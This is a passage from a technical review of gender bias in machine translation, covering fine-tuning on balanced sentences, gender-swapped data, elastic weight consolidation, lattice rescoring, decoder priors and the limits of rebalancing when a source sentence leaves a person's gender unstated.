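Fine-tuning also reduced the masculine default in Hebrew much more than it reduced stereotyping. The ratio of masculine to feminine translations fell from 2.2 to 0.9, which slightly favours the feminine. But the system went from being 26.4 points more accurate on stereotypical roles than on anti-stereotypical ones to 20.2 points more accurate. In German, this gap fell from 13.4 points to 6.5.

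The Hebrew experiment didn't test the hardest conditions. Its 185,000 pairs, from translated TED talks, are over six times as many as *EthioMT* found for Sidama. The Hebrew system also started from the German system's parameters, which improved its translations, and the researchers had no difficulty obtaining Hebrew translations of the 388 sentences. Results could well be worse for a language without these advantages.

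### Making balanced data with a biased translator

The machine-swapped data is flawed because the system being corrected also produces the translations used to correct it. Suppose the script changes "The engineer said he was tired" to "The engineer said she was tired". If the original system still produces the masculine *el ingeniero*, the new training pair teaches the model to use the masculine form for a female engineer.

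The Hebrew figures suggest how often this could happen. If every translation counts as either masculine or feminine, an accuracy of 51.3% and a ratio of 2.2 imply that the original system gave a feminine form to about a third of the women in WinoMT. At that rate, 300 swapped sentences about women would yield about 200 masculine translations. WinoMT sentences are harder than most, so the true number is probably lower.

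Saunders and Byrne also ran a comparison that isolates the effect of machine translation. They fine-tuned one model on the original sentence pairs that contained gendered English words, and another on the same English sentences with machine translations in place of the human ones:

| Masculine translations per feminine one on WinoMT | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 3.4 | 6.3 | 2.2 |
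| Fine-tuned on human translations | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| Fine-tuned on machine translations of the same sentences | 3.9 | 5.4 | 3.0 |
| Fine-tuned on machine translations of swapped sentences | 3.1 | 4.0 | 2.6 |

Replacing the human translations made the output more masculine in all three languages. Gender-swapping then offset some or all of this shift. In German and Spanish, the ratio returned to its level with unswapped human translations, while in Hebrew it remained above the original system's.

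This method, called forward translation, is less common than back-translation, in which a system translates target-language sentences into the source language. Saunders (2021), in *Domain Adaptation and Multi-Domain Adaptation for Neural Machine Translation*, suggests that back-translation is preferred because the errors are in the input and the model learns to produce text written by people. Forward translation puts the errors in the sentences that the model learns to produce.

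But back-translation can introduce gender errors of its own. Spanish *su* can mean "his" or "her", so a biased system could translate *La ingeniera terminó su trabajo* as "The engineer finished his work." The Spanish is correct, but a model trained on this pair learns that "his" can go with *ingeniera*, which weakens the link between English pronouns and Spanish gender. Naik, Rarrick and Chowdhary (2023), whose *Reducing Gender Bias in Machine Translation through Counterfactual Data Generation* extends the work on the 388 sentences, tried both directions in early tests and dropped them because of poor results, which they suspected came from the same circularity.

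Saunders's survey cites a study that found that training a system on its own translations is particularly beneficial for low-resource target languages, since it turns text in one language into training pairs without a second model. But another study in the survey found that the results depend heavily on the quality of the system that generates the translations. The languages whose general translation quality could improve most therefore tend to have the systems most likely to reinforce gender errors.

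### Catastrophic forgetting

Fine-tuning on the 388 sentences improves gender accuracy but reduces general translation quality. The sentences are all short and nearly identical, so a model can fit them perfectly while losing the ability to translate a long news sentence. This loss is called catastrophic forgetting, and nothing in the fine-tuning data penalises it. In the results above, Saunders and Byrne stopped training once BLEU on a separate set of ordinary sentences had fallen by 5%. When they continued until the model had fully learned the 388 sentences, gender accuracy in German rose further, to 85.3%, but BLEU fell from 42.7 to 36.5.

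Errors also do more harm in a small set, because the model trains on each of the 388 sentences repeatedly, whereas a few bad pairs among millions hardly matter. Saunders warns in a survey that misaligned fragments in fine-tuning data can make a model produce nonsense.

**Elastic weight consolidation** (EWC), a remedy that researchers first developed for other neural networks, limits how far the model's parameters can move. It adds a penalty to the training loss:

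L′(θ) = L(θ) + λ Σⱼ Fⱼ (θⱼ − θⱼᴮ)²

L(θ) is the ordinary loss on the 388 sentences, θⱼ is the current value of parameter j, and θⱼᴮ is its value in the original, biased model. Fⱼ, the Fisher information, estimates how important the parameter is for translating the original data. The strength λ balances learning the new sentences against keeping the model's original translation ability.

Suppose λ is 1 and two parameters, with importances of 50 and 0.5, each move by 0.1. The penalties are 50 × 0.1² = 0.5 and 0.5 × 0.1² = 0.005. Training therefore barely changes the first parameter and mostly changes parameters like the second. This works well as long as the parameters that matter for gender differ from those that matter for general translation.

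**Lattice rescoring**, the other remedy, keeps both models. It has three steps:

1. The original system translates the sentence, producing a fluent translation that may have the wrong gender.
2. A program lists every version of that translation that differs only in the gender of its words.
3. The fine-tuned model scores these versions and picks the most probable one.

For "the doctor", the original German system might write *der Arzt*. Each word has a masculine and a feminine form, so the list contains *der Arzt*, *die Ärztin* and the two ungrammatical mixtures. In symbols, if P(y_B) is the set of versions of the first translation y_B, the final translation of the English sentence x is

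y = argmax p_DB(y | x), with y restricted to P(y_B)

where p_DB is the probability according to the fine-tuned, "debiased" model. The fine-tuned model may have forgotten how to translate news, but here it can only change gender, so its other weaknesses do little harm.

| Accuracy / BLEU | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 60.1% / 42.7 | 49.6% / 27.8 | 51.3% / 23.8 |
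| Fully fine-tuned, no remedy | 85.3% / 36.5 | 72.4% / 25.3 | 72.6% / 22.5 |
| Fine-tuned with EWC | 74.2% / 42.2 | 67.8% / 27.2 | 65.2% / 23.3 |
| Rescored with the fully fine-tuned model | 81.7% / 42.5 | 68.4% / 27.7 | 63.8% / 23.6 |

Rescoring kept more than 80% of the accuracy gain in German and Spanish, with almost no loss of BLEU. In Hebrew it kept less than 60%, and EWC did slightly better on accuracy. The researchers attribute this to the weak original system. Rescoring can change the word for "doctor" from masculine to feminine, but if the first translation uses the wrong word or leaves the doctor out, the correct translation isn't among the candidates.

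It also needs a way to list gendered forms. Saunders and Byrne used a morphological analyser for German, a general language-processing toolkit for Spanish and a small set of endings for Hebrew. Occasional invented words in the list do little harm, because the fine-tuned model gives them a low probability, but the model can't choose a feminine form that the list lacks.

Rescoring changes how the system produces its output, so it is not purely a data method. It can therefore be used on systems whose training data is secret. On Google Translate's 2019 translations, it raised accuracy from 53.1% to 68.9% in Spanish and from 53.7% to 64.6% in Hebrew. EWC is not purely a data method either, because it changes the training objective, though it leaves the translation step alone.

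### Swapping both sides of a sentence pair

Naik and colleagues wanted a method that changed only the data. They used the Markov random field that Zmigrod and colleagues had developed to change the gender of real training sentences, so no biased translator was involved. The procedure for Spanish, French and Italian was:

1. **Select simple sentence pairs.** The English sentence had to have at most 20 words, exactly one gendered pronoun, exactly one profession from the list of 194, and no names. It also had to start with a capital letter and end with punctuation, and neither side of the pair could be more than three times as long as the other.
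2. **Swap the English pronoun.** "He" became "she" and so on, with a part-of-speech tagger to decide whether "her" should become "him" or "his".
3. **Swap the translation.** The program changed the gender of the profession, and the random field determined which other words had to agree.
4. **Produce the new words.** The program looked up articles and professions in a dictionary and used an inflection model for the rest, mainly adjectives.
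5. **Keep both versions.** The researchers discarded pairs in which the target sentence hadn't changed, and kept each remaining swap together with its original.
6. **Add ordinary sentences.** They mixed in a few hundred random pairs from the original training data to limit forgetting.

The dictionary in step 4 was added to correct the inflection model, which often got articles wrong and left many profession nouns unchanged. In French and Italian, the random field also rarely marked articles for changing, so the researchers added a rule that changed every article attached to the profession. They also wrote rules for contractions, such as Spanish *de* + *el* = *del*. These languages are closely related and have good tools, but each still needed corrections by people who could recognize the errors.

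Keeping both versions in step 5 balances the data and also helps avoid new associations between gender and context. If the corpus has a male engineer in a sentence about bridges and a female nurse in one about children, adding sentences about female engineers from elsewhere could introduce such associations. With exact pairs, the man and the woman appear in the same context, so only their gender differs.

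| WinoMT accuracy | Spanish | French | Italian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 55.8% | 53.5% | 41.2% |
| 388 profession sentences | 76.8% | 78.2% | 56.8% |
| 388 sentences + random pairs | 75.9% | 72.2% | 55.8% |
| Swapped pairs | 77.2% | 70.6% | 57.3% |
| All three kinds of data | 78.8% | 75.1% | 60.2% |

Fine-tuning on the 388 sentences mixed with ordinary data improved accuracy by 23.0 points in Spanish, 21.6 in French and 19.0 in Italian. BLEU fell by at most 0.4 on any test set, compared with up to 1.2 when fine-tuning used the 388 sentences alone. *Addressing speaker gender bias in large scale speech translation systems* (2025) also mixed ordinary data into fine-tuning, using gender-neutral sentences to reduce overfitting.

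The table also shows that the swapped pairs added little. The 388 template sentences and the random pairs together account for about 87% of the full gain in Spanish and French and 77% in Italian. The swapped pairs, which required a parser, a random field, an inflection model and a dictionary, contributed the remaining three to four points. For a language without these tools, the template sentences are clearly the better choice.

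A natural, gender-balanced set doesn't seem to be a good substitute for either. Naik and colleagues report that when Costa-jussà and de Jorge fine-tuned systems on their balanced Wikipedia biographies, accuracy rose by 10% on stereotypical roles but improved little on anti-stereotypical ones. Perhaps few of the women in the biographies worked in male-dominated occupations.

Swapping also depends on very large corpora. The training data had 76.9 million pairs for Spanish, 134.7 million for French and 35.1 million for Italian. The researchers took at most ten sentences per profession, for a maximum of 1,940 original sentences, but the final sets had only 413 pairs in Spanish, 1,019 in French and 1,041 in Italian. At the same rates, the 1.39 million Tigrinya pairs in the NLLB data would yield between 7 and 41. The limit of ten per profession makes this an underestimate, but the religious content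 and poor alignment of the Tigrinya corpus would lower the yield.

### How "she" became *il*

The French system developed a new error. Given "The hairdresser shouted at the driver because she crashed the car," the model fine-tuned on all three kinds of data produced:

*La coiffeuse a crié à la conductrice parce qu'il a percuté la voiture.*

The new translation makes both people women but translates "she" as *il* ("he"). The original system had made both people men but correctly translated "she" as *elle*. WinoMT still counts the new translation as correct, because *conductrice* is feminine and the test doesn't check pronouns. The error also appeared in ordinary news translations, and only in models trained on the swapped pairs.

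Naik and colleagues traced it to mismatches in those pairs. One example was "If the client does not like the photograph, he pays nothing." The script changed "he" to "she" in English, and the random field changed *le client* to *la cliente* in French. But the random field had no coreference information, so it left the pronoun in *il ne paie rien* ("he pays nothing") unchanged. The resulting pair teaches the model to translate "she" as *il*.

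In another example, "He didn't wait around for the reporter to come calling", the pronoun and the profession referred to different people. The altered English made the person who didn't wait a woman, but the altered French kept *il* for that person and made the reporter a woman instead. The filter in step 1 allowed this because it required one pronoun and one profession but didn't check that they referred to the same person.

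The reverse error, with "he" becoming *elle*, didn't appear. The researchers point out that the selected sentences had about three times as many instances of "he" as of "she". A simple case shows why this matters. Suppose there are 100 original pairs, 75 with "he" and *il* and 25 with "she" and *elle*, and the program swaps every English pronoun but no French one:

| | Translated as *il* | Translated as *elle* |
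|---|---|---|
| "he" | 75 (originals) | 25 (swapped) |
| "she" | 75 (swapped) | 25 (originals) |

Both English pronouns are now paired with *il* three times out of four. The model would do best by always writing *il*, which is right for "he" and wrong for "she". The real program changed some French pronouns correctly, so the imbalance in the actual data was smaller, but it still favored *il*. A balanced set can therefore contain a masculine default of its own if the program makes mistakes on one side of the pair and the original sentences were mostly about men.

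Spanish and Italian didn't show this error, probably because both usually leave out subject pronouns. "She pays nothing" is *no paga nada* in Spanish, which has no word for "she". The risk should be higher in languages that mark the subject's gender on the verb. If a program changed an Amharic noun but missed a verb in the next clause, the pair would have the same kind of mismatch as the French one.

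### Copying the nearest pronoun

In the hairdresser sentence, "she" refers to the driver, and the English doesn't specify the hairdresser's gender. The original French system made both people masculine, while the two fine-tuned systems shown in the paper made both feminine. The researchers saw this often in all three languages, and suggest that the models may have been giving everyone the gender of any pronoun in the sentence without working out whom it referred to.

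A model that copies the pronoun's gender onto every person in the sentence never makes a mistake in training, because each of the 388 template sentences has one person and one pronoun, as do most of the swapped pairs. It would also make no mistakes on WinoMT, at least in sentences with "he" or "she", because the test checks only the person the pronoun refers to. A system that had learned nothing about coreference could therefore, in principle, score close to 100%.

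The fine-tuned models didn't follow the rule every time, since their accuracy was between 56% and 79%. But some of the measured improvement must come from copying, which would do harm in ordinary text. For example, it could turn a woman's male doctor into a woman. To rule out copying, a balanced set would need sentences with two people of different genders, such as "The hairdresser thanked the driver because he had helped her." These are harder to write and translate than the template, especially in languages where the verb agrees with both people.

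### Teaching a model to identify the person first

Garcia Estrada, Mash and colleagues (2026) address this weakness more directly in *Linguistic Knowledge-Infused Fine-Tuning for Mitigating Gender Bias in Machine Translation*. They trained two language models, Mistral-7B and Salamandrata-7B, to identify the people in a sentence and the grammatical clues to their gender before translating it. For the hairdresser sentence, the models would first identify "she" as the driver.

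They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves the model's original parameters unchanged and trains a small correction to them. If W is a matrix of parameters, the adapted model uses

W′ = W + BA

where B and A are two narrow matrices. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and corrections of rank 32, this means training 2 × 4,096 × 32 = 262,144 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 1.6%.

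On MT-GenEval, a test with masculine and feminine versions of sentences, accuracy in translating from English into Spanish rose by 15 percentage points and the gap between the genders fell by 27 points. The trends for Catalan were similar. Mistral, the general-purpose model, improved the most, so the benefit may come partly from making up for a lack of specialised translation training.

The approach is promising for smaller languages because much of the analysis concerns the English sentence. An annotation that "she" refers to the driver is valid for translation into any language. But the annotation doesn't supply the target language's feminine forms or agreement, and Spanish and Catalan are similar enough that success in both is weak evidence that the approach would work for Amharic or Hebrew.

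### What later fine-tuning can undo

*Dual Debiasing* (2025) criticises fine-tuning on non-stereotypical sentences for making models much less usable for other tasks. Naik and colleagues' results suggest that a few hundred ordinary sentences largely solve this problem for translation quality. But recent work shows that fine-tuning on ordinary translations can also make a model lose its ability to handle gender.

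Scholz, Thulke and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning LLMs for Translation*, fine-tuned the language model Llama 3.1 8B on a million Spanish–English sentence pairs. To test whether the model could follow an instruction about gender, they asked it to translate sentences using the opposite gender from the source. After ordinary fine-tuning, it succeeded in only 17.8% of cases in Spanish, more than 30 percentage points below the original model.

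EWC didn't prevent this. It kept the model's average on general tests, such as mathematics and coding, at 65.1, close to the original 66.8 and above the 55.8 from ordinary fine-tuning. But the average for three translation instructions, covering gender, formality and length, fell from 71.1 to 35.3, compared with 32.3 after ordinary fine-tuning and 33.2 with LoRA.

The researchers hypothesize that following an instruction about gender is itself part of translating, so every ordinary translation in the training data updates the same parameters. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) relies on the new task leaving important parameters mostly unchanged, which was possible for mathematics but not for gender. The researchers didn't measure how much individual parameters changed, so this explanation is unconfirmed.

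Adding 800 examples with gender instructions, spread over Arabic, Spanish and German, and 800 general ones worked better, raising gender control in Spanish to 77.9%. It did not improve control of formality, which needed its own examples. When the researchers used all the kinds of examples but worded the instructions differently from those in the test, the average for the three tasks dropped from 67.0 to 33.7, almost as low as with no examples. Like the models that copied pronouns, this one had apparently learned a narrower rule than its test score suggested, in this case to respond to particular wordings.

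### Results in Ukrainian, Maltese and Amharic

Few of these experiments involve languages with both grammatical gender and little data. Ivanovs and colleagues fine-tuned two open translation models, mBART and OPUS-MT, on 1,287 English–Ukrainian sentence pairs that mention a profession. A script put a "female", "male" or "neutral" label in front of each English sentence. The fine-tuned models were then better at translating men and, in three of the four cases, much worse at translating women:

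| Accuracy, before → after | mBART | OPUS-MT |
|---|---|---|
| "Anne is a [profession]" | 42.0% → 8.6% | 13.6% → 19.8% |
| "Anne is an experienced [profession]" | 58.0% → 0.0% | 37.0% → 4.9% |
| "Tom is a [profession]" | 91.4% → 97.5% | 91.4% → 95.1% |

Overall accuracy hardly reflects the collapse. It fell from 81.8% to 77.5% for mBART and rose slightly for OPUS-MT, from 76.4% to 77.6%. Only two of the ten test templates were about a woman, and the researchers counted masculine translations of neutral sentences as correct, so a system that used masculine forms for everyone would score 80%.

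They suggest that the labels conflicted with what the models had already learned and that the set was too small. Size can't be the whole explanation, since 388 sentences were enough in German, Spanish and Hebrew. Those sentences mentioned equal numbers of women and men, whereas the Ukrainian ones were chosen for their professions and may well have mentioned more men than women, as is usual. Models can't learn from labels to produce feminine job titles if the training sentences rarely contain them.

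*From Measurement to Mitigation* (2025) adapted several methods developed for English to Maltese, a Semitic language with grammatical gender, but applied them to language models rather than translation systems. Swapping words from a list changed 17.4% of the sentences in the training data to the opposite gender. The methods were simple enough to transfer, but some of the material was machine-translated, and a native-speaking linguist had to correct it by hand.

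Fine-tuning has worked better for translation into English than out of it. *Translate With Care* fine-tuned the translation model mBART-50 on a small set of translations from Turkish, Persian and Indonesian into English, which removed most of the bias. It also tested Estonian and Azerbaijani, which were absent from the training set, to see whether the improvement carried over. To get gender right in English, however, a system mostly only has to choose the correct pronoun.

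Scholz and colleagues fine-tuned a smaller Llama model on a million Amharic–English pairs, also with English as the target. Its score on COMET, an automatic measure of translation quality, rose from 45.6 to 71.5. The same fine-tuning added only 4.9 points in Spanish. A developer working on Amharic therefore has a much stronger reason to fine-tune on ordinary translations, the kind of training that damaged gender control in Spanish and Arabic. It is unknown whether this training also damages gender control in Amharic, because the researchers knew of no resource for testing it and left Amharic out of that part of the study.

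## What models learn beyond the word counts in their data

Rebalancing and gender-swapping rest on the idea that a model is biased because masculine forms outnumber feminine ones in its training data. At its simplest, the idea applies word by word. If an Italian corpus contains the masculine *diventato* ("become") more often than the feminine *diventata*, the model will be biased toward *diventato*, and adding enough sentences with *diventata* should remove the bias.

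Conti, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Voice, Bias, and Coreference*, tested this idea on speech translation from recorded English into written Spanish, French or Italian. The words "I have become a student" don't state the speaker's gender, but the voice gives clues to it. They chose systems trained on a single public dataset so they could count how often each form occurred in it. They compared their main system, a Transformer covering several languages, with three Conformers, one per language, which process the audio differently from the Transformer.

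For a word with a masculine form m and a feminine form f, they calculated two numbers:

masculine share in training = count(m) / (count(m) + count(f))

masculine preference of the model = p(m) / (p(m) + p(f))

The Transformer's gender bias did not simply mirror word counts. The masculine share averaged 68% in Spanish and Italian and 71% in French, yet most of the feminine words the Transformer produced were the rarer form of that word (88% in Spanish, 86% in French and 92% in Italian). A system that always chose each word's more frequent form would have produced none of these.

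These percentages are less striking given that the masculine form was more frequent for about nine in ten of the words tested, so nearly any feminine output would be a rarer form. The Conformers got only 39% to 50% of feminine words right, compared with 77% to 81% for the Transformer, but 84% to 89% of the Conformers' feminine outputs were also rarer forms.

The published counts allow a fairer comparison, which is how often the Transformer wrote the feminine for each kind of word:

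| Feminine outputs | Words more often masculine in training | Words more often feminine in training |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 173 of 394 (44%) | 24 of 46 (52%) |
| French | 130 of 317 (41%) | 22 of 38 (58%) |
| Italian | 140 of 332 (42%) | 12 of 25 (48%) |

A word's own counts seem to change the outcome by 6 to 17 percentage points, but they are far from determining it. The right-hand column contains few words, and the comparison doesn't control for who was speaking.

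### The decoder without the voice

The counts could still determine the model's starting preference, which the speaker's voice then overrides. Conti and colleagues tested this by removing the voice. The model's encoder turns the audio into vectors, and its decoder writes the translation using those vectors and the words it has already written. The researchers replaced the encoder's output with zeros and measured which gender the decoder still preferred.

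| Average masculine share | Training data | Transformer decoder alone | Conformer decoder alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 68% | 76% | 64% |
| French | 71% | 81% | 63% |
| Italian | 68% | 73% | 64% |

The Transformer's decoder alone preferred masculine forms more strongly than their share of the training data would suggest. The masculine *diventato* had a 57% share in the data, but the decoder gave it a preference of 85%. When the decoder could also use the audio of a woman speaking, it preferred the feminine *diventata* at 99%. Even for words that the full system wrote in the feminine, the decoder alone preferred the masculine form, with an average preference of 58% to 71%.

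The researchers conclude that the model had learned a general pattern, that masculine forms are more common, rather than a separate fact about each word. This is plausible, but they don't report how closely the decoder's preference for each word followed that word's count, which would be the most direct test. The decoder also still receives the earlier words of its translation, which may contain gender clues.

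A stronger masculine default doesn't necessarily produce more errors. The Conformers' decoders leaned less toward masculine forms than the training data did, but these systems misgendered women far more often than the Transformer. Their final choices correlated more strongly with the decoder's preference (0.62 to 0.65, compared with 0.38 to 0.47 for the Transformer), so they relied less on the speaker's voice.

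The researchers also hid parts of the audio to see which ones affected gender. Hiding up to 20% of it, starting with the most influential parts, reversed the gender of 52% to 67% of the Transformer's feminine words but only 19% to 25% of its masculine ones. The system seems to write a feminine form only when it has evidence for one, and a masculine form otherwise. In the reversed cases, the most influential English word was often "I", which links the gendered word to the speaker.

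This limits how far the finding applies to text, where "I" comes without a voice and the decoder has fewer cues that could override its default. (Conti and colleagues don't recommend relying on the voice, because doing so would misgender people whose voices don't match expectations.) The test also covered only three related languages, all with plenty of data, and only 309 to 453 words in each. It is unclear whether a model trained on a small Amharic corpus would learn an equally general default.

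### Whether text models use the pronoun

In written text, a pronoun often provides evidence of a person's gender, as the voice does in speech. Manna, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026), in *Gender Disambiguation in Machine Translation*, examined how three language models use pronouns when translating from English into Italian. The first is Llama 2. The second, TowerBase, is Llama 2 further trained on monolingual text and parallel corpora, and the third, TowerInstruct, is TowerBase further trained on translation instructions. All three are decoder-only models, which have no separate encoder and process the English and the Italian as one continuous text.

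The researchers measured each model's prior, the gender it assumes without evidence, by replacing "he" and "she" in WinoMT with "they". They compared this prior with the share of sentence pairs in which the model got both the "he" and "she" versions right.

| | Llama 2 | TowerBase | TowerInstruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Masculine forms when the source has "they" | 85.3% | 85.6% | 75.2% |
| Men translated correctly | 80.8% | 78.4% | 72.9% |
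| Women translated correctly | 23.3% | 22.6% | 52.0% |
| Both versions of a pair correct | 13.1% | 12.3% | 36.7% |

Llama 2 wrote feminine forms in about 15% of cases with "they" and 23% with "she", so the pronoun made little difference. TowerInstruct relied on the pronoun much more. After instruction training, accuracy rose 29 points for women and fell 8 points for men, and the share of correct pairs nearly tripled. If the training had only made the model more inclined to write feminine forms, accuracy for men would have fallen about as much as accuracy for women rose, and the share of correct pairs would have changed little.

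TowerBase is the more instructive case for data-centric mitigation because its additional training on translations didn't reduce the masculine prior, even though it changed the model internally. Attention weights show how much a model draws on each earlier word when it writes the next one. In one part of the network, the weight on "she" or "her" during the translation of the job title rose from 0.11 in Llama 2 to 0.17 in TowerBase and 0.19 in TowerInstruct, so most of the increase came before the translations improved. The model may have learned to detect the pronoun before instruction training but to act on it only afterwards.

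However, attention weights don't prove what caused an output, and the researchers don't know which aspect of instruction training helped. The instruction examples may have contained better evidence about gender, in which case the improvement still came from data.

Even the better models don't treat all occupations alike. In the earlier tests by Manna and colleagues on three encoder–decoder models, "he" could change the translation of "librarian" from *la bibliotecaria* to *il bibliotecario*, but "she" never changed the translation of "mechanic" to *la meccanica*. Stereotypically female occupations made up 62% to 82% of the pairs that those models got right. The models therefore have associations with particular words as well as a general default.

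The default can be the stronger of the two. Attanasio, Plaza-del-Arco and colleagues (2023), in *A Tale of Pronouns*, tested mT0, a model trained to follow instructions in many languages. When it translated stereotypically female occupations into Spanish, it got 86% of the men right and only 37% of the women. A model that relied on stereotypes alone would have done better with the women. (WinoMT takes its stereotypes from US labour statistics, so the masculine form of some of these occupations could still be the more common one in the training text.)

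Attanasio and colleagues also estimated how much each English word contributed to the gender of the translated occupation. According to their text, the pronoun contributed about 14% less when the models misgendered a woman than when they got her gender right, with no such pattern for men. According to the table's caption, the sign of this difference means the opposite, but that is probably a mistake, since the rest of the paper depends on the reading in the text.

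They then picked four sentences in which the pronoun had contributed little, translated them by hand and added them to the prompt of another model, Flan-T5. This raised its accuracy in Spanish from 65.1% to 72.2%, while four randomly chosen sentences raised it to 68.9%. The model's training data hadn't changed, so some of the original error came from the model not using a clue it could use.

Some translations are inconsistent about one person's gender. An Italian version of *You're still dry, you're just being nice* in *ConGA* describes the same listener with the feminine *asciutta* ("dry") and the masculine *bravo* ("good"). A general default to one gender can't explain both choices on its own.

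### Words split into pieces

Word counts also affect how a model stores words. A translation model has a fixed vocabulary of words and fragments, which a program called a tokenizer builds from a sample of text. Common words usually get their own entry, while the model assembles rarer ones from several fragments.

Suppose the model's vocabulary has an entry for Spanish *doctor* but not for *doctora*. To write *doctora*, the model must produce *doctor* and then add *a* rather than start a new word. If these two steps have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, *doctora* has a probability of 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36, while *doctor* followed by a new word could have up to 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. A perfectly trained model would give *doctora* the same total probability whether or not the word was split, but a real model has to learn from limited examples that "she" should affect the second piece.

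For *Exploring the Impact of Training Data Distribution and Subword Tokenization*, Eluz, Limisiewicz and colleagues (2023) collected masculine and feminine translations of 40 occupations from native speakers of German, Spanish and Hebrew. In all three languages, the feminine forms tended to be split into more subword tokens than the masculine forms. The difference was smaller in Spanish, which often replaces an ending (*consejero*, *consejera*) where German adds one (*Mediziner*, *Medizinerin*).

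After the researchers accounted for word frequency, the difference in the number of pieces between the anti-stereotypical and stereotypical forms had no significant effect on how accurately the model translated the anti-stereotypical form in any of the three languages (p = 0.78, 0.62 and 0.39). Before that adjustment, the model tended to translate the anti-stereotypical form less accurately the more pieces it had compared with the stereotypical one (correlations of about 0.4 in magnitude), but rare words have more pieces and are also harder to translate for other reasons. With only 40 occupations, the test could have missed a small effect.

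Other studies of splitting have had mixed results. In *How to Split* (2021), Marco Gaido and colleagues found that speech translation systems writing French and Italian one character at a time handled gender better than systems using the standard fragments, but translated less well overall. Eluz and colleagues cite a later study of text translation into Czech and German that found about as much gender bias in character-based systems as in fragment-based ones. None of these languages is low-resource, and splitting could matter more in a language like Amharic, where a verb's uses are spread across many forms.

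This study found that frequency matters, which seems to conflict with the speech results. The scoring may partly explain the difference. Eluz and colleagues counted a translation as correct only if it used one of the words their native speakers had suggested, so a rare word could score badly even when its gender was right. They also seem to have analysed masculine and feminine forms together. Masculine forms are more common and models translate them more accurately, so a general masculine default would link frequency to accuracy even if no word's own count mattered.

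### A test of equal counts

Eluz and colleagues also tried balancing the occupations directly. They fine-tuned each system on equal numbers of translations of "He is the [profession]" and "She is the [profession]", and updated only the vectors that represent the vocabulary entries. In a second version, they first added every masculine and feminine form to the vocabulary as a whole word.

| Accuracy / stereotype gap (ΔS) | German | Spanish | Hebrew |
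|---|---|---|---|
| Original system | 62.2% / 12.5 | 56.3% / 16.7 | 52.1% / 40.4 |
| Balanced fine-tuning | 67.1% / 21.5 | 58.9% / 20.0 | 54.0% / 35.1 |
| Balanced fine-tuning with whole words | 67.8% / 21.7 | 58.0% / 18.2 | 52.4% / 40.7 |

Keeping the words whole raised accuracy only in German, by less than a point, and reduced BLEU by 0.9 to 4.5 points compared with the original systems. Fine-tuning on equal counts worked better and narrowed the gap between men and women (ΔG) in all three languages. But the gap between stereotypical and anti-stereotypical roles grew in German and Spanish, even though the fine-tuning set had as many female mechanics as male ones.

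A general shift towards the feminine could produce this result. Suppose a system translates "she" correctly for 40% of nurses and 5% of mechanics, and fine-tuning triples the odds of a feminine form for both. Accuracy rises to 67% for nurses but only 14% for mechanics, so the gap grows from 35 points to 53. Closing it would require a larger increase in the odds for mechanics than for nurses. Equal numbers of new examples don't provide that when the original training data was much more skewed for one occupation than for the other.

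### What this means for balancing

Balancing a single word in the training data may achieve little if the model has learned a general masculine default. For *diventato*, the training data favoured the masculine by 57 to 43, or about 1.3 to 1, while the decoder favoured it by 85 to 15, or about 5.7 to 1. Even if balancing the word removed its entire share of the preference, the decoder's odds would only fall to about 4.3 to 1 (5.7 / 1.3), still an 81% preference for the masculine. This rough calculation uses one example and assumes that the effects of the word's own counts and the general default multiply.

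The general masculine default still comes from data, since a model has nowhere else to learn that masculine forms are more common. But it can learn this pattern from adjectives, participles and verbs, most of which a list of occupations leaves out. Conti and colleagues counted spellings, so their masculine share for *diventato* ("become") includes sentences about objects as well as people. Text about objects may therefore contribute to a default that affects people, though none of these studies measured how much.

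Conti and colleagues suggest that rebalancing alone may be insufficient, but they didn't test this by retraining their systems on balanced data. A gender default that extends across words could even help, because a correction learned from some words might carry over to others. This happened in Saunders and Byrne's fine-tuning, though less in Hebrew than in German or Spanish.

Equal counts of masculine and feminine words also don't ensure that a model uses the pronoun in the source sentence to choose the gender in its translation. A corpus could contain *ingeniero* and *ingeniera* equally often, but only in translations of English sentences that never mention the engineer's gender. A model couldn't learn from these pairs to connect "she" with *ingeniera*. It would need pairs in which the English states the gender and the Spanish matches it.

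## When the source sentence does not state a person's gender

Sentence pairs in which the English states the gender can teach a model to follow "she". They don't help with "The doctor had been busy", which has no pronoun to follow, although a Spanish translation must begin with *el médico* or *la médica*. Suppose 60% of the matching translations in the training data are masculine. If the model gives the masculine form a probability of q and the feminine form the rest, its average loss on these sentences is

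L(q) = −0.6 log q − 0.4 log(1 − q)

The loss is lowest where its slope, −0.6/q + 0.4/(1 − q), equals zero, which is at q = 0.6. The best possible model therefore reproduces the proportions in its data. But a system that outputs the most likely form will write *el médico* every time, even though only 60% of the data uses it.

Rebalancing can change which form wins, but it can't make the system right about everyone. The English sentence is the same whether the doctor is a man or a woman, so the system writes the masculine form equally often for both. Call that share m. The system misgenders women at a rate of m and men at a rate of 1 − m, and the two rates always add up to 100%:

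| Training data and output method | Women misgendered | Men misgendered |
|---|---|---|
| 60% masculine, likeliest form | 100% | 0% |
| 60% masculine, form drawn at random from the model's probabilities | 60% | 40% |
| 50% masculine, form drawn at random | 50% | 50% |
| 60% feminine, likeliest form | 0% | 100% |

If half of the doctors are women, the overall error rate is ½m + ½(1 − m) = ½ in every row. With exactly balanced data, neither form is more likely, so the choice between them is arbitrary and still wrong for about half of the people described.

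A translation system could make fewer errors in total by using labour statistics to choose a gender. If 90% of nurses are women, a system that translates every nurse of unstated gender as female is wrong only 10% of the time. But all of its errors affect male nurses, and it achieves this rate by always following the stereotype.

Some reported improvements may make translations fairer without making them more accurate. Manna and colleagues found that instruction training made masculine forms less common when the source had "they". If half the people in every occupation were women, this change would shift errors from women to men without reducing their number.

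*ConGA* reports that both models it tested translated people of unstated gender as masculine far more often than feminine. It suggests that the models made too little use of gender clues in the English, although by its own definition these sentences contain none.

Sometimes a neighbouring sentence states the person's gender, and a system that translates whole paragraphs can use that information. Otherwise, the system can ask the user, show several translations or choose words that don't reveal gender.

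### Uncertainty in the wrong places

A system can only respond in these ways if it detects that the gender is missing. In principle, the model's own probabilities could show this, because a model that has seen both forms should divide its probability between them. Entropy measures how evenly it does so:

H = −q log₂ q − (1 − q) log₂(1 − q)

This is 1 bit when the two forms are equally likely, 0.97 bits at 60–40 and zero when the model is certain.

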